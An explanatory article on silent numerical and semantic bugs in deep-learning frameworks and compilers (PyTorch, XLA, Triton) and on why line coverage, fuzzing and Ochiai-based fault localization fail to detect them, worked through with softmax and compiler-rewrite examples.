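# Numerical and semantic bugs in deep-learning software, and why coverage-based testing misses them

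## How deep-learning software computes, and how it is tested

Deep-learning software trains and runs neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and nearly all the work of fitting and using one is arithmetic on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Model developers seldom write this arithmetic themselves. They call a framework, a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, which uses compilers and hardware libraries to run it. Few of the framework's users read the code of those compilers and libraries.

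All of these layers contain bugs. Some stop the program, so someone notices. Others return wrong numbers from a run that otherwise looks normal, and the model trains badly or gives bad answers with no sign that the underlying software is at fault. Programmers have long used coverage, a record of which parts of the code the tests execute, to judge and guide their testing. How much coverage helps find bugs that only produce wrong numbers depends on how the layers compute and on what a tester can know about the right answer.

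### From a line of Python to the processor

The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three layers of deep-learning software. The framework provides operators, each a single tensor computation such as a matrix multiplication, which a developer combines into a model. The compiler turns the model into code suited to particular hardware. At the bottom, a hardware library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS supplies kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a given processor. In the survey's example, a developer writes a convolution, a reshape and a linear layer. The compiler removes the reshape as redundant and turns the convolution into a matrix multiplication, so the operations that run differ from those the developer wrote.

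The line `y = torch.log2(x)` computes the base-2 logarithm of every element of the tensor `x`. By default, PyTorch executes operators eagerly, one at a time as Python reaches them. The call goes to a dispatcher in the C++ part of the framework, which selects the operator's kernel for the device that holds `x`. The kernel writes its result to memory, and Python moves on to the next line.

*PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the other route, a compiler that users switch on with `torch.compile`, and also uses `log2` as its example. The compiler's front end, TorchDynamo, reads the program's bytecode (Python's own intermediate instructions) and collects the PyTorch operators into a graph. It also generates guards, which check on later calls that the graph's assumptions, such as those about input shapes, still hold. The back end, TorchInductor, then replaces `log2` with simpler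 operators, a natural logarithm followed by multiplication by 1/ln 2, or 1.4426950408889634. It had 191 such replacements at the time of the paper. The result becomes the body of a loop that loads an element, takes its natural logarithm and multiplies by the constant.

A scheduler next merges loops. It lists the pairs it can legally combine, ranks them by the type of merger and the memory traffic saved, and merges them in that order, skipping any merger that is no longer legal. It repeats this process until no pairs remain. TorchInductor then generates a kernel in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large models. The kernel for `log2` is a few lines long. It processes the tensor one block at a time and masks off the surplus positions in the last block. Triton's compiler translates the kernel into machine code, which the GPU executes.

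Merging operators, which compiler engineers call fusion, reduces reads and writes to memory. PyTorch's *Getting Started* (2025), a documentation page, gives a very small example, a cosine followed by a sine. An eager run reads a tensor from memory twice and writes one twice. The fused kernel reads once and writes once, because it keeps the cosine in a register, a storage cell inside the processor. Fusion saves more on softmax, the last step in most classifiers, which turns a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^xᵢ by the sum of all the exponentials. According to Triton's tutorial *Fused Softmax*, computing softmax in separate steps on a matrix of M rows and N columns takes 5MN + 2M element reads and 3MN + 2M writes. A fused kernel takes MN reads and MN writes, roughly a quarter of the traffic.

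This saving makes testing harder, because testers cannot simply print an intermediate value that never reaches main memory. XLA, the compiler behind JAX, has the same problem. According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, XLA first applies rewrites that suit any hardware, then rewrites for the particular chip, and it fuses operations in both stages. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports on testing XLA for TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors, and describes XLA's fused kernels as black boxes to standard debugging tools.

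### Numbers in finite precision

Processors store most tensor elements as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. Each has a sign s, an exponent e and a mantissa m, and represents the value (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × m, where the bias is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents. More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring numbers. The bit counts and ranges below come from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a study of arithmetic on NVIDIA's GPUs; the gaps follow from the number of mantissa bits.

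| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0078 |

Float32 has about seven decimal digits of precision and float16 about three. Bfloat16 has between two and three but keeps the full range of float32. When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the processor normally rounds it to the nearer one. The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Near 65,504, neighbouring float16 numbers are 32 apart.

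Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Badash and colleagues use the example of 65504, −65504 and 1 in float16. Adding the first two gives exactly 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If −65504 and 1 are added first, their exact sum is −65503, which float16 cannot represent, so it rounds to −65504, and adding 65504 gives 0. Every addition in both orders follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

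GPU kernels routinely reorder additions because they split long sums among many threads. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists several design choices that change the order of additions within a matrix multiplication, including the size of the tiles into which a kernel cuts the matrices and the number of running totals it keeps. Libraries such as cuBLAS select a kernel according to the shape of the matrices and the type of GPU. A single device typically gives the same result from run to run, but two types of GPU may use different kernels. Their matrix units also round differently from one generation to the next. Badash and colleagues multiplied the vector (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), for which exact arithmetic gives 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returned 0.0020 and its L40S returned 0, although neither chip was faulty.

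A compiler can also change the number format partway through a computation. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* follows the JAX expression `-((a @ b) * 0.125)`, in which `@` stands for matrix multiplication. JAX passes XLA a graph that does the multiplication, scaling and negation in bfloat16. After optimisation, a single fused kernel remains, which does the scaling and negation in float32 and then converts the result back to bfloat16. The compiler adds these conversions itself, and they don't affect the result here because multiplying by 0.125, or 2⁻³, changes only the exponent. In a longer chain of operations, though, the compiled program would skip roundings that an eager run performs, and the two results could differ without either being wrong.

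Rounding errors are usually small, but overflow causes large ones. A result beyond the largest value of its format becomes infinity, which has its own bit pattern in the standard. This can happen even when the final answer would fit. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), another page of the documentation, gives the example of computing the length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) in float32. The true length is about 1.41 × 10²⁰, well within range, but the intermediate squares are 10⁴⁰, which is too large for float32, so PyTorch returns infinity.

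Some operations on infinity, such as infinity divided by infinity, have no meaningful value, so the processor returns NaN, "not a number". *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) shows how overflow leads to NaN when softmax is computed in float32 straight from its definition on the inputs 10, 100 and 1000. The exponential of 10 is 22,026.5, but the other two overflow to infinity, so their sum, the denominator, is also infinite. The first output is 22,026.5 divided by infinity, which is 0. The second and third are infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, although the correct values are 0 and 1 to within rounding. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest input from every input first. The result is mathematically the same, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, but the largest exponent is now 0, so no exponential can overflow.

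Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so a single one can spread through a whole model. Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* that GPUs lack the exception flags that CPUs use to record such events, so developers have to insert their own checks. When Kloberdanz and colleagues trained a small network with the unprotected softmax, its parameters turned to NaN after a couple of passes through the data. They note that PyTorch and Keras, another framework, continue training even after this happens.

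### Bugs, failures and silence

A bug is a defect in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes in a particular run. Zhang and colleagues define a bug in a deep-learning library as any deficiency that keeps the library from meeting its requirements or specifications. By that definition, a library can contain a bug for years without failing, because no run supplies an input that triggers it. The unprotected softmax, for example, is accurate on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, so a run on those inputs does not expose its bug.

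It is also a clear case of a numerical bug, which is code that would be right in exact arithmetic but gives a wrong result in finite precision. A semantic bug is code that computes something other than what its author or documentation specifies, because of a wrong operation, rewrite or assumption about the inputs. For example, a loop that skips the last row of a matrix would be wrong even in exact arithmetic. The disagreement between the A100 and the L40S is neither kind of bug if the specification doesn't set the order of addition.

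Numerical and semantic bugs overlap. *SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty softmax that adds the largest input to every input instead of subtracting it. The wrong sign is clearly a semantic bug, but it causes a failure only because of finite precision. Softmax does not change when all its inputs shift by the same amount, so in exact arithmetic the function still returns the right probabilities. In practice it also does so for the inputs 0 and 1, but for 1000 and 1001 the exponentials overflow and the output is NaN.

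Whether a bug is silent is separate from its cause. Cano and colleagues sort the failures of XLA on TPUs by how hard they are to catch. If the compiler itself crashes, it leaves a trace that points to the offending step. If the compiled program crashes or hangs, engineers can see the failure, but only on real hardware. Silent numerical miscompilations are the hardest to catch. The compiled code does not do what the source program specifies, yet it runs to the end and returns corrupted tensors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call the same behaviour in `torch.compile` a correctness bug (*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*). Among 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, they found 57 about such bugs, almost as many as about crashes of compiled programs or of the compiler.

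### What a test can observe

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that they trigger. For example, one line of a function might check whether the caller supplied a mask, and the next line might add the mask to some scores if so. A single test with a mask executes both lines, but full branch coverage also requires a test without one.

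Fuzzing is automatic testing with large numbers of generated inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer alters existing inputs at random, keeps those that reach code no earlier input reached, and alters these in turn. For example, it might change one dimension of an ordinary matrix multiplication to zero. If this input is the first to reach the branch for empty tensors, the fuzzer keeps it to alter further.

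A test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. For softmax, a tester can work out by hand that two equal inputs must each receive a probability of one half, so a test that compares the function's output with those values has an exact oracle. A fuzzer that produces thousands of inputs an hour has no precomputed answers for them. Often its only oracle is whether the program crashed, which misses silent bugs because they by definition produce wrong results without crashing.

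Differential testing provides a stronger oracle by running the same computation on two implementations and comparing the results. Triton's tutorial runs its fused softmax and PyTorch's own on a random matrix of 1,823 by 781 elements, an irregular size chosen to exercise the kernel's padding. The test passes if the two outputs agree to within a small tolerance. Deep-learning software has many such pairs, such as a compiled model and its eager version, or the same program on a GPU and a CPU. Rathnasuriya and colleagues examined 397 reports of numerical bugs in GPU programs and concluded that testers could check every program against a CPU version. Differential testing misses mistakes that both implementations share.

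A test of tensor code can seldom require one exact output, partly because the outputs are so large. The product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices has nearly 17 million entries, each a sum of 4,096 products, which is too many to work out by hand. A slower program could compute them in higher precision, but the results of a correct float32 kernel would still differ in the last digits. PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, or even that the first product in a batched multiplication will match the same product computed alone. Many slightly different outputs are therefore acceptable, and someone has to decide how large a difference to allow. According to Cano and colleagues, silent miscompilations are so hard to catch because the oracle must distinguish a bug from a harmless change in the order of addition.

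An exact reference is possible for one important operation, matrix multiplication, provided that the tester knows which GPU ran it. Badash and colleagues probed NVIDIA's matrix units with specially chosen inputs and recovered the order and rounding of their additions. They could then reproduce matrix products from three GPU architectures bit for bit on a CPU, for matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096. The result does not by itself extend to a fused kernel, where the compiler makes new choices about the surrounding operations and their formats.

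Coverage avoids these difficulties because a tool can measure it on any program that runs, without knowing what the program should return. Engineers use it to judge test suites, steer fuzzers and locate faults. All three uses assume that wrong behaviour is related to which code runs. But the softmax with the wrong sign executes the same lines whether it returns correct probabilities or NaN, so for bugs like this one, line coverage can't show whether a test triggered the failure.

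## Why passing and failing runs can execute the same code

Yang and colleagues' softmax function with the wrong sign is eight lines of Python, short enough to work through by hand. If its input is empty, it returns an empty list. Otherwise it follows the five steps in the table. The second step adds the largest input, m, when it should subtract it. In the table, the exponential is assumed to come from an array library such as NumPy, which returns infinity on overflow.

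| Step | Inputs 0 and 1 | Inputs 1000 and 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest input, m | 1 | 1001 |
| Add m to each input | 1, 2 | 2001, 2002 |
| Take the exponentials | 2.718, 7.389 | ∞, ∞ |
| Add them up | 10.107 | ∞ |
| Divide each by the sum | 0.269, 0.731 | NaN, NaN |

Both pairs should give 0.269 and 0.731. For 0 and 1, the wrong sign multiplies both exponentials and their sum by e², which cancels in the division. For 1000 and 1001, the factor is e²⁰⁰², far beyond the largest floating-point number.

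In float32, exponentials overflow for arguments above about 88.7, so the function fails once the largest input exceeds about 44. It also fails when all the inputs are very negative. For inputs of −1000 and −1001, for example, both exponentials round to 0, and dividing 0 by 0 gives NaN. A test suite that only used inputs between −10 and 10 would pass no matter how many tests it contained.

Yang and colleagues run four tests. The tests with inputs (0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) pass, while those with inputs (1000, 1001) and (10000, 10001) fail. All four execute the same six lines in the same order, and only the values differ.

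With an array library, the function runs to the end even when an exponential overflows. Python's `math.exp` raises an error on overflow, so a version that used it would stop at the exponentials in the two failing tests and never reach the last two lines. The bug would no longer be silent, and coverage would differ between the passing and failing tests.

### Identical records, identical scores

The coverage record C(t) of a test t may be the set of lines the test executes, the set of branches, or the whole sequence of lines in order. Any score, threshold or trained classifier that uses only coverage is a function f of that record. If a passing test p and a failing test q have the same record, then f(C(p)) = f(C(q)) for every f, so neither a better formula nor more computing power can distinguish the two tests from coverage alone.

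A test suite can therefore reach 100% coverage and still miss the bug. Two tests, one with an empty list and one with 0 and 1, execute every line of the faulty softmax and both outcomes of its only `if` statement, and both pass. Adding a third test with 1000 and 1001 exposes the bug but leaves coverage at 100%.

If a coverage-guided fuzzer already has the input (0, 1) and happens to generate (1000, 1001), it discards the new input because that input executes no new code. A fuzzer that also checks outputs for NaN would report the bug, but coverage would not have guided it to that input.

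Spectrum-based fault localization has more to work with, because it also takes into account which tests failed. It scores each line by how closely its execution matches the failures, then ranks the lines. A widely used score is the Ochiai coefficient, which comes from molecular biology. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, compared nine such formulas on a standard set of small C programs with known bugs, and Ochiai gave the best results. Let F be the number of failing tests, and let e_f and e_p be the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute a given line. The score of the line is

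e_f / √(F × (e_f + e_p)).

The score is 1 for a line that every failing test and no passing test executes, and 0 for a line that no failing test executes. In the softmax example, both failing tests and two passing tests execute each of the six lines, so each line scores 2/√(2 × 4), or about 0.71. The line that returns an empty list scores 0 because no failing test runs it. The ranking therefore rules out that line but can't separate the other six. More passing tests of the same kind would not break the tie. With 20 of them, each of the six lines would score 2/√(2 × 22), or about 0.30. Other formulas based on the same counts would give different values, but the six lines would still be tied.

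*FDG* (2021), a paper on choosing tests that help with diagnosis, uses the term "ambiguity group" for a set of program elements executed by exactly the same tests. A new test can split such a group by executing only part of it. No test can split straight-line code, because every run that executes the first line also executes the last, unless an error stops it.

In code with more branches, localization can succeed even when a passing and a failing test have the same record. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts fractions but swaps only the numerators when it should swap two whole fractions. The mistakes cancel on the list 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, which ends up correctly sorted, but not on 3/1, 2/2, 4/3, 1/4. Both runs execute all five blocks of the program. Ochiai still ranks the faulty block first, with 0.58 against at most 0.50 for the others, because three other tests use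 lists that need no sorting and so skip the swap. In the softmax function, only an empty input can skip the faulty line, and it skips the four lines after m as well.

Crashes also help locate faults. *Evaluating data-flow coverage in spectrum-based fault localization* (Ribeiro, de Araujo and colleagues, 2019) uses a function that should return the largest element of an array but skips the first one. Two of the five tests fail. For the array 4, 3, 2 the function returns 3, and for an array containing only 4 it reads past the end and crashes. Ochiai gives the faulty statement and the one before it a score of 0.63, while the rest score 0.35 or 0. This result depends on the crash, which stops that test from executing anything further. Without that test, the faulty statement would score 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.5, and so would every other statement but one.

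### From a faulty line to a failed test

Executing a bug is not enough to expose it. *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail: execution must reach the fault, the fault must make the program's internal state wrong, and the wrong state must lead to wrong output. The dissertation extends work by Larry Morell, who in 1984 separated the condition under which altered code changes a computation from the condition under which that change affects the output.

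Voas wanted to find the places in a program where faults can easily go undetected, and gave an example for each condition. A fault in a rarely executed statement can go undetected because tests seldom reach it. If a statement replaces x by its remainder after division by 10,000,000 and x is almost always below 100, a wrong constant can go undetected because most other constants would also leave x unchanged. If a program outputs x × y and y is almost always zero, x can be wrong without affecting the output. On this view, executing a statement without seeing a failure gives only one data point about whether the statement is correct. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) turned the conditions into three probabilities that a tool can estimate for each section of a program: that it is executed, that it affects the data, and that the affected data change the output.

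Later authors added a fourth condition, revealability, because a test can miss a wrong output. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, trace the resulting RIPR model (reachability, infection, propagation and revealability) to Li and Offutt. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, teaches it from Ammann and Offutt's textbook, *Introduction to Software Testing*. Revealability requires the tester to observe "part of the incorrect portion of the program state", in the wording of lecture notes from George Mason University. This is demanding for a tensor with millions of elements. A test that compares only the first row with a reference will miss an error in the last.

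The faulty softmax meets the conditions of reachability and infection on 0 and 1, because execution reaches the faulty line and the shifted values are 1 and 2 instead of −1 and 0. The division cancels the error, so the output is right. On 1000 and 1001 the error reaches the output, but a test may still miss it. For example, an assertion that no output is greater than 1 passes on NaN, because the comparison "NaN is greater than 1" is false. By contrast, the softmax that omits the shift causes no infection on small inputs such as 1, 2 and 3, because its intermediate values are all correct.

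Coverage measures only whether a test reaches the code. *SmartFL* (2025) similarly criticizes spectrum-based fault localization for ignoring the program's semantics, which determine whether a test triggers and detects a fault. The paper's method models whether the program's values are correct.

A wrong value can still change coverage if it sends a later `if` statement down another path or causes an exception. Du and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is common in ordinary software. They planted more than 40,000 small artificial bugs, called mutations, in ten open-source projects and analysed over a million test runs. Executing a mutation made the state wrong in 64.3% to 94.1% of cases, and 84.9% to 92.6% of those errors lasted to the end of the test. The wrong state usually appeared as an abnormal method exit, such as an uncaught exception, which often cut the test short. Silent numerical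 bugs raise no exceptions, so these rates are a poor guide to tensor code. A finding that probably carries over better is that between 18.5% and 89.4% of the mutations that the tests missed had produced wrong states that a stricter check might have caught.

### Why tensor code leaves so few traces

Tensor code contains few branches that depend on data values. For example, many neural networks use the ReLU operator, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A programmer handling one number at a time might write it with an `if` statement, and branch coverage would then show whether any test had supplied a negative number. A tensor kernel instead takes the larger of each element and 0. The same instruction runs for every element, so a test with only positive numbers gets full coverage.

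Masks have a similar effect. The fused softmax kernel in Triton's tutorial reads each row of a matrix into a block whose length is a power of two. A row of 781 elements goes into a block of 1,024, and the kernel fills the 243 surplus positions with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. If a programmer filled them with 0 instead, the denominator for a row of 781 zeros would be 1,024 instead of 781, and the probabilities would sum to about 0.76 instead of 1. A row of 1,024 elements has no surplus positions, so its result would be right. Both runs execute the same lines of the kernel. If the programmer had handled short rows in a separate branch, coverage would have recorded whether a test used one.

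Testers of a compiler also have to choose between measuring coverage of the compiler, meaning which of its lines run while it translates a model, and coverage of the generated code, meaning which lines of the resulting kernel run when the model processes data. The wrong numbers appear in the generated code, but ordinary tools don't measure its coverage. A Python coverage tool records only lines that the Python interpreter executes, and an instrumented build of a C++ library counts the library's own lines, not the machine code it creates while running. Testers would learn little even if they did instrument the kernels. The kernel that TorchInductor generates for `log2` is a few lines without a branch, so a single run covers it completely. Each new model also produces new kernels, so there is no fixed program whose coverage could build up over time.

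If a program is compiled once and then run on many inputs, the compiler's coverage cannot depend on those inputs. Suppose a compiler simplifies x × y / y to x. For x = 3 and y = 2, the original and simplified programs both return 3. For x = 3 and y = 0, the original returns NaN because it divides 0 by 0, but the simplified program still returns 3. The compiler ran before either input was supplied, so its coverage is the same for both.

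Passing and failing runs can also execute the same code when their models differ. A compiler pass (a step that rewrites the model's graph) might delete any two consecutive reorderings of a tensor's dimensions on the assumption that they cancel. Swapping the rows and columns of a matrix twice restores the matrix. But moving the first dimension of a three-dimensional tensor to the end twice turns (a, b, c) into (b, c, a) and then (c, a, b), so deleting the two steps changes the result. If the three dimensions have the same size, the output still has the right shape, but its elements are in the wrong places. The pass executes the same lines on the graph it leaves correct and on the graph it breaks. High coverage of this pass would show that tests had exercised the rewrite, but not that any of them had used a graph on which the rewrite is wrong.

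### Same path, missing branch, untested path

Coverage misses the bugs in both the reordering pass and the softmax function, but for different reasons. The faulty softmax follows the same path for (0, 1) and (1000, 1001) but returns a wrong value for one of them. Changing a plus to a minus fixes the bug without altering any path through the function, so coverage is the same for both inputs before and after the repair. Coverage alone cannot reveal bugs of this kind, which are also common outside deep learning. Yang and colleagues collected 809 real Python bugs in which the fault lies inside an expression, and Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in fewer than one in six of them.

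The reordering pass should check whether the two steps cancel, but it has no branch for this. Coverage measures only code that exists, so a test suite can reach 100% without ever trying the harmful case. Measuring coverage on the faulty program therefore reveals this bug no better than it reveals a wrong sign. However, a repaired version of the pass would have a branch that only the harmful graphs take, and another compiler may already have one. If testers measured their suite's coverage on that other compiler, they would find that no test takes the branch. The test they wrote to reach it would also expose the bug in the first compiler, provided that they checked that compiler's output.

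Coverage can reveal code that the tests never run. For example, a library might index small tensors with 32-bit integers and switch to 64-bit code for tensors of more than 2³¹ elements, about 2.1 billion. If all the tests use small tensors, the coverage report shows that the 64-bit code never ran. An engineer can then write a test for it, and a coverage-guided fuzzer will keep an input that reaches it. Both still need an oracle to check whether the result is right.

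When a test suite misses a bug, more coverage might have helped if the tests never ran the faulty code. But if the code ran and returned the right answer, higher coverage of it would have made no difference.

### Can checks and finer records restore the signal?

An assertion that checks a value can make passing and failing runs take different paths. For example, a programmer could add a line to the softmax that stops with an error unless every output lies between 0 and 1. The two failing tests would then take the error branch, and the two passing tests would not. Coverage would distinguish them, and a fuzzer would keep the first input that reached the error. In this way, coverage can reveal any bug, provided that someone has written the right check.

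But the information comes from the assertion, and whoever writes it must already know a property that correct values have and wrong values lack. The assertion is therefore a partial oracle, and coverage only records whether it held.

The position of the check also matters. Yang and colleagues apply the Ochiai formula to checks instead of lines, counting the tests that violate each one. The check on the output scores 2/√(2 × 2), or 1, because exactly the two failing tests violate it, but it sits at the end of the function and only confirms that something went wrong. A check that no shifted value is positive sits directly after the faulty line. All four tests violate it, so it scores 0.71, the same as the lines themselves. The formula relies on differences between passing and failing tests, so it can't distinguish a property that every test violates from a rule that is too strict. Yang and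 colleagues therefore have a language model patch the suspicious line and run the tests again. Changing the plus to a minus makes all four pass, whereas a patch at the output doesn't repair the failures.

The check on the shifted values is better at detecting the bug. It fails even on 0 and 1, where the final answer is right, so a tester would not need to think of trying large inputs. In RIPR terms, it reveals the infection without needing it to propagate to the final answer. Such checks are hard to place in compiled code because fusion keeps intermediate values out of main memory. Requesting one of these values can make the compiler build a different kernel, and a bug that depends on fusion may then disappear.

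Another response is to record more than which lines each run executes. Counting how often each line executes does not help with the softmax, because (0, 1) and (1000, 1001) have the same number of elements and give the same counts. Data-flow coverage records definition-use pairs, which link each assignment to a variable with the places where the program later reads that value. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with line coverage on 163 real bugs in five Java programs. Depending on the ranking formula, data-flow coverage placed up to 50% more bugs among the 15 most suspicious lines. It also slowed the tests more, with an average overhead of 353%, compared with 102% for line coverage.

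This improvement does not extend to the softmax, because its four tests have identical data dependences and a definition-use pair shows only where a value came from, not what it was. The study also leaves out the kind of code in which the problem is worst. Its tool does not record pairs inside a single block of straight-line code, so Ribeiro and colleagues excluded bugs in methods that consist of one block, as a branch-free kernel does.

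Recording relations between values comes closer to distinguishing passing runs from failing ones. In the softmax, comparing each exponential with the sum would separate them. Every exponential is smaller than the sum when the tests pass, but both are infinite and therefore equal when the tests fail. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2025) examined 17 kinds of features in 310 bugs from 20 Python projects in *How Execution Features Relate to Failures*. Comparisons between two variables had an overall rank correlation of 0.845 with failure, against 0.520 for definition-use pairs and 0.473 for executed lines. However, executed lines were still the best at placing the faulty line among the top five. A comparison can identify the failing runs but point to a symptom far from the line that needs fixing.

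Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, tested whether the two kinds of evidence work better together. For each of the same 310 bugs, they trained a model to tell failing from passing runs by such features, then weighted the coverage scores by each feature's importance in the model. The share of bugs whose faulty line ranked first rose only from 15.3% to 16.1%, and random weights did at least as well, at 17.3%. They attribute this to the 72% of bugs that came with a single failing test, which many features separate from the passing tests equally well. A ranker that learned feature weights from bugs in other projects, combined with evidence from the order of execution, raised the share to 29.0%. So values carry information that coverage lacks, but a tool needs outside knowledge to use it, either from other bugs or from a person who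 can state what the values should be.

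## Numerical bugs traced through the arithmetic

Released compilers contain bugs that coverage misses in the same way as the one in Yang and colleagues' small softmax example. Four of them, one in XLA and three in `torch.compile`, are simple enough to check with a calculator.

### A rounding error that became zero

Some programs need to know how much a number loses when they store it in a narrower format. One use is quantization-aware training, which prepares a network to run in low precision. Another is multi-word arithmetic, which represents a precise number as the sum of two less precise ones. In a case from Cano and colleagues, the code converts a float32 tensor to float16, converts it back and subtracts the result from the original:

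```
q = x.astype(f16)
r = x - q.astype(f32)
```

For x = 0.1, the float32 value is 0.1000000015 and the nearest float16 number is 0.0999755859. The residual r is the difference between them and should be 0.0000244156, but XLA's compiled code for TPUs returned exactly 0.

Both conversions were still in the graph after XLA's high-level optimisation, so an engineer who inspected that graph would have found nothing wrong. XLA dropped them in the next stage, when it compiled the graph into a fused kernel. By default it keeps intermediate values in 32-bit registers, so the kernel never rounded x and computed x − x. All 131,072 residuals in the affected kernel were zero, whereas between 93.7% and 100% were nonzero on the reference platform. A program that stored q and r as a pair of float16 numbers and later added them would get 0.09998 instead of 0.1, no better than q alone.

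Splitting the kernel to inspect q makes the bug disappear, because XLA then rounds q to 16 bits when writing it to main memory. The fused kernel skipped this rounding. The residuals from the split kernel match the reference bit for bit. Cano and colleagues found the cause by reading register values inside the intact kernel. The fix forces 16-bit rounding in that kernel and does not change the 32-bit arithmetic in the rest of the model.

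In the kernel, this is a same-path bug. Float16 represents 0.5 exactly, so its true residual is 0 and the faulty kernel returns the right answer. The kernel executes the same instructions for 0.1 but returns a wrong answer. Most inputs trigger the failure, so testers need a better oracle more than better inputs. In the compiler, the bug is closer to a missing branch, because XLA skipped the conversions without checking whether the program relied on them.

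Skipping a rounding step can also make a subtraction return a nonzero result when it should return zero. Many processors have a fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction, which computes a × b + c and rounds only once, at the end. A post on PyTorch's developer forum, *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, describes a function that computes exp(x × scale − x × scale), which should always equal exp(0), or 1. PyTorch returns 1 in eager execution and infinity after compilation.

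Suppose x and scale are both 100,002. Their exact product is 10,000,400,004, which float32 rounds to 10,000,400,384. An eager run rounds both products the same way, so they cancel. If the compiled code rounds the first product but computes the second inside an FMA, the difference is 380, and exp(380) overflows. Softmax contains the same pattern because it subtracts the largest input from every input, including itself. This subtraction is the standard protection against overflow, but in the post's second example it no longer works as intended, because the compiler calculates the largest value in one kernel and recalculates the inputs with an FMA in another.

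### A sum that is almost 1

In exact arithmetic, the outputs of softmax add up to 1, so TorchInductor saves computation by replacing their sum with the constant 1.0. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, found that this shortcut changes the answer of a program that takes the softmax of a tensor, adds up the outputs and applies `floor`, which rounds down to a whole number.

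The identity fails in finite precision because every division and addition can round. The effect is easiest to see in float16. With six equal inputs, each output should be 1/6, which float16 stores as 0.16663. The table shows the running sum of the six outputs, rounded after each addition.

| Outputs added | Sum before rounding | Sum in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33325 | 0.33325 |
| 3 | 0.49988 | 0.50000 |
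| 4 | 0.66663 | 0.66650 |
| 5 | 0.83313 | 0.83301 |
| 6 | 0.99963 | 0.99951 |

The floor of 0.99951 is 0, but the version with the constant returns 1. Feng and colleagues' program uses float32, in which the sum is much closer to 1, but `floor` still turns any shortfall into a difference of 1. With two equal inputs, each output is exactly 0.5, so both versions return 1.

The compiled program gives the mathematically correct answer. Feng and colleagues still count this as a bug because the compiled program behaves differently from the eager one. PyTorch's developers confirmed the report but had not fixed the bug when the paper appeared.

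The compiled function returns the same constant for every input, so passing and failing inputs take the same path. The compiler's rewrite rule uses an identity that is exact when softmax is applied to a single element, since the output is then 1, but the rule doesn't check for that case. A repair could add the check, which would create a new branch, or remove the rule without adding one.

In another bug that Feng and colleagues found, a later operation amplifies a small error. The program uses ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps a negative number x to e^x − 1. It computes elu(x) + exp(elu(x)), which passes through zero when elu(x) is about −0.567. Near that point the two terms almost cancel, and the compiled and eager programs get slightly different remainders. The difference is tiny until a later operation divides by the remainder. Few random inputs fall close enough to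 the critical value, so the trigger, as Feng and colleagues describe it, requires a tensor with at least 10,000 elements. This bug, which PyTorch's developers have fixed, also depends on the input values and not on the execution path.

### A special case left out

The polygamma functions are successive derivatives of the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. PyTorch's eager code treats the first two, digamma (n = 0) and trigamma (n = 1), as special cases. Li and colleagues describe a bug in the C++ code that `torch.compile` generates for the same operator. The generated code called a digamma routine for n = 0 and a general polygamma routine for every other n. The general routine is mathematically valid for n = 1 but less numerically stable there, so the compiled model had larger errors. The developers fixed the bug by calling a trigamma routine when n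 = 1.

This is an example of a missing branch. Tests with n = 0 and n = 2 would together execute both branches of the faulty code and pass. At least one of the five fuzzers that Li and colleagues evaluated generated calls to polygamma, but none exposed the bug. The eager code did handle n = 1 separately, so a tester who measured coverage there could have noticed that no test used that value, then run such a test through the compiler.

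Measuring coverage of the compiler itself would be less useful, even after the repair. The rule is a single line of Python that builds a string of C++ code, and the new condition is inside that string, so a Python coverage tool records the same line for every n.

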